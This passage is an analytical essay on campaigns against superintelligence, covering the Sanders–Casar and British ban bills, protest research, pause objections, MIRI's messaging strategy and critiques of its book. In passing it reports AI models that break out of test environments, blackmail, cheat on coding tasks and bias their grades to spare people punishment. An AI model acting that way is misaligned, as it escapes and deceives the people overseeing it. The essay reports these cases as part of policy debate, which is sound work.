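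The Future of Life Institute is best known for open letters. In March 2023 it asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no lab stopped. Its October 2025 statement asked for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. More than 100,000 people signed. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI notes that they included Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Signing takes very little effort, so these totals don't measure how many people would vote or march. The range of signatories is more valuable, because it makes a ban harder to dismiss as one party's demand.

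Stop AI, a much smaller group in the San Francisco area, uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025. That September, one of its founders spent about a month on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Members also hoped to present the danger of extinction to a jury at their trials. The protests got press coverage, but neither company changed its plans.

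### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard, the ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

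The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year. Until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. After that, companies would need the department's permission both to develop and to deploy these systems. The bill would also give the United States part of the off switch MIRI wants. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

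Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Several employees of AI companies still endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

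The most controversial part is a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. A pessimist could fairly defend the aim by answering that a ban has to take effect before the dangerous system exists, but the bill is still badly drafted. If a law forbids products that millions of people use every day, officials will probably enforce only some of it, and AI companies will lobby hard over which parts.

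Some people who worry about superintelligence also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Near-hopeless researchers complain instead that the bill does too little. The pause would end once the department had written rules, and the department would then have to judge which advanced systems were safe. MIRI says that no regulator knows how to do that. Without an international ban, the bill would bind only American developers, but it does tell the department to work with the State Department on one.

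### The midterms and the veto

The bill went to committee in both chambers and has not become law. On 3 November the Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On those figures, if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump would almost certainly veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Overriding his veto would take every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

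Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders intends to reintroduce this one in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The idea became somewhat more urgent in early November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its own research.

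The skinny bill may be the better choice for someone with almost no hope. It covers the step most likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, and it would be easier for a nervous legislator to support. But it would be hard to write, because programmers at every frontier lab already use AI to build AI. Legislators would have to define how much help is too much, and the full bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" without defining it.

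The election was about more than the risk of extinction from AI. Sanders said in the Senate that 46 of 47 communities had voted to restrict data centres, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. But Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that people also oppose data centres because of electricity bills and noise. A new member who won by campaigning on electricity prices could reasonably think that lowering them is enough.

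Wiblin expects Congress to make progress without overriding a veto. It could pass measures that both parties like, such as better protection against model theft, or attach funding for an AI regulator to a bill the president can't easily veto. It could also question company staff under oath. He doubts that any of this will be enough. In his view, the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and a supermajority would require another event at least as shocking. If he is right, campaigners have less power to create political will than they hope, and much of their value lies in having a bill and a list of willing legislators ready when such an event happens.

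### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids arguments about how to compare machine and human intelligence, but it makes it difficult to prove that a system is illegal before it has caused serious harm. The bill therefore relies heavily on its power to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could be used to build a superintelligence.

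Three days later, about 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government refused to support the bill, though Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further.

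Sobel's aim is more modest than passing the bill as it stands. He wrote that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". A British ban wouldn't stop the American and Chinese companies, so it would be useful mainly as a diplomatic example. The government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down an AI model in an emergency. In March a group of MPs had proposed a similar power over data centres and AI systems as an amendment to another bill. The rejection is a discouraging sign for pessimists, because the government turned down even MIRI's fallback, the off switch, despite perhaps the best-organised superintelligence campaign in any parliament in the world.

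### Whether protest works

Nobody has measured the effect of AI protests on legislation, so the evidence has to come from other movements. It is hard to tell what a protest itself changed, mainly because large protests happen where people already care. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott addressed this problem by studying the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Fewer people attended where it rained, so they compared rainy places with otherwise similar dry ones. They estimated that each additional protester produced between 7 and 14 extra Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections, and found that members of Congress from places with larger rallies voted more conservatively.

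That is a large effect, but those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people who had a major party to vote for. If the same multiplier applied to the 300 people who marched in London, their march would add between 2,100 and 4,200 votes nationwide.

Wasow studied Black-led protests of the 1960s in *Agenda Seeding* (2020). Democrats gained between 1.6 and 2.5 percent of the presidential vote in counties near nonviolent protests. He used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate the effect of violent protests, and found that they moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans. Even the low estimate would matter in a close election. These results suggest that violence could undo all the gains made by a movement's peaceful members.

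Stop AI's blockades are more extreme than a march but less extreme than a riot. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), in which people read about or watched protests of varying extremity. Blocking roads and damaging property reduced support for the movements that did it. But a radical group can still increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants for *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). People supported a moderate animal-rights or climate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

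Ostarek and colleagues found some evidence of this outside the laboratory, published in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group of people the protest had not reached, so other news that week could explain part of the change.

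These findings are compatible, since Stop AI may make itself unpopular while making PauseAI look sensible. But that requires people to tell the two apart. Most British adults had known Friends of the Earth for decades, whereas somebody who first hears of PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI and Pull the Plug in the same week could easily take them for one organisation. Until the moderate groups are better known, they are likely to get less benefit from a radical group, and more of the blame for it, than the climate studies suggest.

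### The argument that a pause would backfire

The best-known case against a pause is *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) by Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. She argued that a pause would hurt alignment research because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4 or weaker ones. She thought the field had made little progress before it had capable models to experiment on. She also argued that AI might leap forward when the pause ended, and that research would move underground or to countries with looser rules, since a realistic pause would not cover the whole world.

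A pause could lead to a leap in the size of training runs once it ends, a problem known as hardware overhang. Suppose the largest possible training run grows fourfold each year, and governments stop training for a year while companies keep buying chips. The first run after the pause could be four times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, companies would have reached that size gradually and tested the models in between. If background progress continues at a fraction k of its usual pace during a pause of length L, the pause delays the frontier by only (1 − k) × L. A one-year pause would therefore gain six months if k is one half. If k is 1, it would gain no time and would remove the year of warning that testing intermediate models could have provided.

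Katja Grace of AI Impacts had answered part of this nine months earlier in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She argued that people in AI safety had dismissed slowing down too quickly, as though only a perfect global ban would count. She noted that societies regularly hold back technologies that look valuable, such as nuclear power and human genetic engineering. She also questioned the idea that rivals have to race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off with the weapon whatever the other does, but if the weapon is likely to kill everyone, including whoever builds it, neither side gains by hurrying.

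Grace's point about incentives is correct if leaders believe in the danger, and Trump's remark about winning shows that the American president doesn't. Her point is more useful for identifying what campaigners have to change than for describing how governments now behave. Her historical examples are also easier cases, because a country that gave up nuclear power had other ways to generate electricity and didn't expect a rival to gain military control of the world by building reactors.

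The hardware objection depends on the kind of pause. Companies have less reason to buy chips if they can't train on them, though they can still run existing models on them. A pause that also limits chip production, as MIRI's draft does, would leave a much smaller stock of chips. Sanders and Casar's bill lets companies keep buying, so Belrose's warning applies to it more directly. The objection about alignment research has weakened since 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. A pause in late 2026 would leave them with models that break out of test environments and cooperate in groups of hundreds, and they could learn plenty from those before anyone trains the next generation.

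Her third reason, that rivals would gain, is the strongest argument against a national pause for people who think alignment may succeed, because they have good reason to care whether a careful or a careless company builds advanced AI first. Researchers who see almost no hope for alignment expect the same result from either company.

In terms of the two-world model, Belrose's claim is that halt work does harm in the easy world, so d is negative. Halt work is worth (1 − e) × b + e × d. With b = 1, someone who gives the easy world a 5 percent chance should still favour a halt over doing nothing unless d is below −19. For someone at 20 percent, the limit is −4. Belrose is far more optimistic. *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), which she wrote with Quintin Pope, puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 1 percent. At that level, even slight harm in the easy world would make a pause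 a mistake, so most of the dispute about backfiring comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

### A short pause or a national one

Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter. In his *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. Miotti wrote that the slowdown AI executives proposed in September 2026 "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". PauseAI wants a pause to last until an international agency decides that more powerful AI can be developed safely, so the pause could last for generations if alignment takes that long.

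If alignment needs 30 years, a six-month pause provides one-sixtieth of that time. The MIRI team estimates that if only the American industry stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a national pause would also gain only about that long. After that, China would determine how fast AI advances.

A short pause has value even if catastrophe is certain. Delaying catastrophe by six months would give eight billion people a combined four billion more years of life, about as much as 55 million full lifetimes. Few campaigns could hope to achieve that much. But the benefit depends on the pause actually delaying catastrophe, and an overhang could cancel some or all of the delay.

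The larger question is whether a short pause makes a long halt more likely. In the invented example near the beginning, a halt cut one researcher's risk estimate from 95 to 20 percent. If a pause raised the chance of such a halt by two percentage points, by creating a working regulator and giving diplomats time, it would lower the risk by 1.5 points. The risk would rise by the same amount if the pause instead lowered that chance by two points because legislators felt they had dealt with the problem.

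Both pauses and bans have precedents. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. Most people would want a pause to end this way, but a pessimist fears that an AI pause would end with confident rules for something nobody understands. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961 with a huge series of tests, but two years later the three countries still signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably did more than the moratorium to bring about the treaty.

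So a campaigner with almost no hope has reason to support a pause that creates lasting measures, such as inspectors, a register of chips or a legal duty to negotiate. The Sanders–Casar bill would create some of these, but a voluntary six-month break at a few companies would create almost none. Such a break is probably worth much of a campaigner's time only if it doesn't reduce support for a halt. Wiblin can value a slowdown more highly because he thinks extra time with roughly human-level models would let companies check them and improve their alignment methods.

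### Whether these beliefs license violence

Critics ask why someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone on Earth shouldn't attack it. Yudkowsky added to this criticism when he wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even in a country outside the international agreement he proposed. Some readers took this as a call for terrorism.

He replied that he was describing how states enforce a treaty. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, and he preferred to say so openly. Governments would use that force predictably, against people who had been warned and could avoid it by obeying the rules. He has consistently opposed violence by individuals because he thinks it would be wrong and would not work.

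The practical part of his answer is that an attack on one company would achieve little because, on his own premise, rivals would soon replace any company that stopped. It would also make the public less sympathetic, as Wasow's results suggest, and governments less willing to listen to people asking for a treaty. A person who accepts the pessimists' whole argument therefore has less reason to attack a lab than someone who wrongly thinks a single company is the problem.

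Arguing only that violence would be ineffective is not enough, because a desperate person may convince himself that his own plan is the exception. A firm rule against violence is safer, and Yudkowsky's warning against convenient assumptions supports such a rule. An argument may also provoke violence that it doesn't justify. Most people who believe that abortion is murder would never hurt anyone, but a few have bombed clinics. Campaigners who tell millions of people that AI companies will kill their children should expect some dangerous people to be listening, so they have a duty to keep repeating the rule against violence.

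ControlAI works through elected politicians. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an "absolute commitment to non-violence" and a deliberately measured tone. Stop AI also committed itself to nonviolence. In November 2025 it announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he might try to harm people at AI companies. Stop AI had expelled him and told the police about its fears. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

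## Telling the public and policymakers about extinction risk

MIRI hopes to bring about a halt by changing what people believe. Under its May 2024 communications strategy, its staff say plainly that superintelligence built by present methods will kill everyone. The aim is for officials, their advisers and voters to understand this, and for officials to then pass laws strong enough to prevent it. MIRI leaves marches and blockades to other groups, though some of its staff join protests as individuals.

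### From a blunt statement to a strong law

MIRI puts so much weight on understanding because it expects ordinary political compromise to ruin any serious AI bill. Legislators build coalitions by giving up a little of what they want, and a ban with a few gaps may be useless. MIRI thinks they will hold firm only if they "actually get it", meaning they see that a misaligned superintelligence would kill their own children. A legislator who supports a bill for another reason, such as dislike of technology companies, could easily trade away the clauses that matter.

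MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their staff. Some of them can't judge technical claims, so it also wants to persuade the people they consult, especially those with national security experience who are used to thinking about risk. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and doesn't think it has to. It addresses the general public because elected officials want to please their constituents. It also keeps arguing with technical readers, since only they can hold it to a high standard.

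MIRI divides its content into "rock" and "wave". Rock content, such as books and websites, should stay useful for years, while wave content follows the news. Somebody might hear about extinction risk on a talk show, read a book about it, and then subscribe to a newsletter that reminds them of it. MIRI started with rock content because it expected that work to be most valuable over time, and the book was the main result. AI StopWatch, its daily news service, is wave content. MIRI hopes that readers who come for news about jobs or privacy will be more willing to consider the long-term danger.

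MIRI also decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It thought nobody could demonstrate the most worrying ones until it was too late, though it supported people who demonstrated lesser ones. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already in short supply and it wanted other people to speak for it.

### The dispute over bluntness

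Several people told MIRI's communications manager that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay within the range of acceptable opinion, and protect its credibility by not sounding strange. MIRI refused, partly because many other groups already worked that way. It said that many people at those groups privately agreed with MIRI but gave a weaker message in public. It also thought that audiences were tired of political performance and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, MIRI was asking for a worldwide halt, and it thought people would agree to such a large request only if they heard the full reason for it. MIRI accepted that being blunt might mean fewer invitations in the short term.

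Scott Alexander describes the other side in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He puts the risk below 25 percent and counts himself among those looking for the least bad incremental steps. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, study how AIs form goals, and decide on bigger measures once the danger is clearer. They believe a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. Alexander writes that MIRI likens this approach to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. He adds that both sides are sincere and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations.

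If Alexander is right that they are sincere, MIRI's complaint about watered-down messages applies to fewer people than MIRI suggests, because someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent is being candid when they say so.

Soares made the fullest case for plain speech in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners pick up the speaker's attitude, so a person who seems ashamed of a belief teaches others to treat it as shameful. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

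Soares also disagrees with a friend about why SB 1047 failed. He describes it as a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and ask for rules with real force. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the mildness had made the bill look suspicious, because people who expect everyone to die don't usually ask for annual reports. He argued that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had not understood that the issue was extinction, since they had objected to AI regulation because of China and because it would protect established companies. He admits that the episode fits both explanations.

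Part of the dispute is about how much a modest law would reduce the risk. In a hypothetical example, a moderate campaign has a 30 percent chance of winning a modest law, and a blunt campaign has a 3 percent chance of winning a halt. A pessimist might think the law would cut the risk by 1 percentage point and the halt by 75, which gives the blunt campaign an expected cut of 2.25 points and the moderate one 0.3. Someone who puts the whole risk at 20 percent might expect a cut of 5 points from the law and 15 from the halt, which gives the moderate campaign an expected cut of 1.5 points and the blunt one 0.45. Both can be right to pursue the campaign they favor, provided neither campaign reduces the other's chance of success.

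### How the book was received

MIRI's figures for the success of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly measure attention. MIRI reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list and that interviews with its authors drew millions of views. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi recorded early ranks of eighth among nonfiction titles on Apple Books and second in Britain.

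The endorsements are more informative, because Soares disclosed whom he had asked. He thought MIRI had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Famous people who received unsolicited emails mostly didn't answer, and most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment. This is fairly good evidence that some serious people outside AI would publicly endorse a blunt message. A friend of Soares's who was involved with SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements but still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, and a message that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

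The reports that the book has influenced members of Congress also come from MIRI. In June 2025 Soares wrote that none of the members who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. Harvard Law School's notice for *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) says that people have cited the book in Congress and the House of Lords, but the notice is publicity for an event, and citations don't show that the book has changed any votes. MIRI wrote in late 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

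Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year, while Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but described it as a chore to read. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer added, fairly, that someone overconfident and inconsistent can still be right.

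### Experiments on talks and messages

In March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes to about 180 people at Harvard, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a short survey that 89 people completed both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

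| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, though most people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers' estimates rose most, as MIRI would hope. None of the ten experts became more worried, but with so few this could easily be chance.

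The study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, the audience's average estimate was three times the 16.2 percent that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey with a similar question. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. The second survey came right after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted a week. Soares was the speaker and a co-author. The result is encouraging for MIRI but is very weak evidence about voters who would never go to such a talk.

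AI Impacts had less encouraging results with short arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an experiment in which about 570 people, over four rounds, estimated the risk from very advanced AI, read one of eleven arguments (one of which was a control), and then estimated the risk again. In the first round, far more participants lowered their estimate than raised it. Every argument, including the control, scored between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale for how compelling it was.

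AI Impacts found that the argument from expert opinion did worst. This counts against Soares's advice to ask dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't, though the question may still work in conversation, where it mainly gives the speaker confidence. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about bad new agents, which are more central to MIRI's case, did less well.

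In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners not to lead with extinction. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

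They explain this by saying that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. These psychological explanations are plausible, but the test shows only which messages people prefer. A message that ranks last can still persuade the few hundred officials MIRI most wants to reach. The test also measured what people thought would move them to act, not whether they later acted.

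Trippenbach and colleagues expect worry about everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks. This could work for many kinds of regulation but is a less reliable way to win a halt, because a voter who fears unemployment may be content with retraining, and a parent with an age limit on chatbots. MIRI's plan depends on people wanting the particular law that would prevent extinction. Covering jobs on AI StopWatch while keeping extinction at the centre of its other work seems a sensible compromise for MIRI.

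Film is another way to reach people who don't read about AI. MIRI promoted a 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc*, in which two of its staff appear. The film's team told MIRI that it sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI says the film has not reached a critical mass of viewers, and ticket sales don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Polls and the incidents of 2026

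Many people say they are worried about AI, whatever persuaded them. The first three rows below use the same statement, so you can roughly compare the groups.

| Question | People asked | Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war? | 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% agreed | Kestin and Soares |
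| The same | 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% agreed | Kestin and Soares |
| The same | 89 people about to hear Soares | March 2026 | 93% agreed | Kestin and Soares |
| Does AI's effect on jobs concern you? | about 10,000 people in the US and four European countries | June 2025 | 57% concerned | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Americans | cited November 2026 | 67% too quickly, 2% too slowly | Wiblin |
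| Should the government keep AI safety rules even if they slow development? | Americans | cited November 2026 | four in five said yes | Wiblin |

Wiblin cites the last two results without giving the wording, sample size or dates, so the table paraphrases the questions. Neither question is about a ban on superintelligence. People can also agree with a statement without caring much about it. In the June 2025 survey, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. AI had risen by the November 2026 election, but Wiblin places it only fourth or fifth among the reasons voters turned against the government.

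Figures from before 2026 give little sign that warnings had changed overall public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in polls between 2023 and 2025 were worried about losing control of AI, with no clear rise. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the heads of the main labs signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Reports of this concrete harm seem to have raised public interest in regulation within a few weeks, after two years of expert warnings had failed to do so.

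Something similar may have happened in 2026, if Wiblin is right about how much the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation influenced Congress. No one appears to have asked the same people the same question before and after those events, so the best evidence for the effect of communication alone comes from before July. By then, ControlAI's private meetings with British politicians had clearly succeeded in winning signatures for regulation, though not for a ban. The letter from MPs and peers supporting a ban came only after the hacks, but ControlAI had always planned to move on to a ban, so the incidents can't be the only reason for the letter.

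Coxon's resignation post was in the blunt style MIRI recommends. Readers may have found him credible partly because he was an insider who had just given up his job, and the hacks had probably made them more ready to believe him too. Warnings may have most of their effect this way, by giving people an explanation to use when something goes wrong. Wiblin expects that after another shock, informed campaigners will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence" because it is simple and easy to explain. If he is right, MIRI's years of repetition could matter a great deal in the weeks after a shock, even though they barely moved the polls.

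### Barnett's objection that nothing could prove MIRI wrong

Responding to MIRI's strategy in 2024, Matthew Barnett argued that its researchers rarely predict anything new that would happen before the disaster. He put the risk below 20 percent and thought it premature to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments. He later expanded the objection with two colleagues in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an obvious interest in the answer.

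Barnett and his colleagues dispute the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that present training methods produce AIs with alien aims. They argue that such a theory should predict something about present AIs, yet millions of people use these systems every day, in situations their training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to appear friendly. Barnett and his colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker's homemade cookies would be consistent with a plot to poison the office. They add that the misconduct cited in the book's online supplement, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants, looks human rather than alien.

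Yudkowsky's main defence is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Climate scientists can forecast the year 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. But as one reader of MIRI's strategy pointed out, they also forecast 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear before impact. Another reader mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from watching birds that people would fly, though he could not have described an aeroplane. That example supports the claim that superintelligence is possible much more than it supports a confident forecast of what superintelligence would do.

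A better defence is that predictions test a theory only against rivals that make different predictions. Someone who expects powerful AI agents to turn out well may predict the same next five years as someone who expects them to kill everyone, so those years can't show which of them is right. This is a good reason not to dismiss the pessimists, but it is also a reason for them to be less certain, since they lack the kind of evidence that usually justifies 95 percent confidence.

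Some of their premises can be tested in the meantime. Changing Lanes' critical *Book Review* complained that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it, he added a note about an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would. The reviewer thought this might be an early sign of AIs having wants. But sparing a stranger from punishment is hardly an alien aim, so the result also supports Barnett. The break-in at Hugging Face is more sinister, but it too falls far short of an attempt to kill everyone.

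### Whether the book argues well

Clara Collier is worried about superintelligence herself and has followed MIRI for years. In *More Was Possible*, she judges the book less coherent than its authors' old blog posts. Her main complaint is about fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. She thinks the claim that researchers get only one try depends on such a jump, yet the book covers it in two sentences. If AI improves gradually, she argues, researchers can learn from each generation and get more than one try.

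She also objects that the book emphasizes that engineers grow modern AIs instead of designing them. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to design AI by hand. If the danger comes from the nature of superintelligence, the training method can't be important to the argument. If the method does matter, training on human writing might make AIs less alien. Kestin raised the same possibility at Harvard, and he and Soares suggest that it may be why the experts in the audience were not persuaded.

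*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the book's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. The story in the book's second part deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity. The post compares superintelligence to a killer asteroid. People's existing knowledge of spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would get only one attempt because a miss would kill everyone. Similarly, researchers would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience of one that could succeed.

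Collier conceded in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had overstated her point about takeoff, but she still thought the book's scenario required a radical break between the first general AI and earlier systems. *Contra Collier on IABIED* is right that gradual progress doesn't create a second chance at the final step. But the chance of succeeding on one attempt depends on how closely work on earlier systems resembled that step, and Collier is right that the book should have defended its view on this. Christiano and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about the same question, and the book does little to settle it.

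Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, also wrote a critical review of the book. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he explained that he was disappointed mainly because he had expected the strongest version of the book's arguments. The reply had argued that nobody could be more than 90 percent confident in every step of the optimistic case, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance. He wrote that someone could consistently believe that the risk is 10 percent and that only a worldwide moratorium would lower it, but he knew of nobody who did. He preferred to try many approaches at once, and thought the book's strategy was closer to relying on just one.

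His answer matters for MIRI's strategy. An official convinced that the risk is 10 percent may reasonably choose safety standards, better monitoring and more research over a halt. The case for accepting nothing short of a halt depends on the stronger claim, so MIRI can't switch to the weaker one when critics object. The technical readers MIRI invited to judge its arguments have found gaps in them, and officials will ask people like them for advice.

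### Alarm and fatalism

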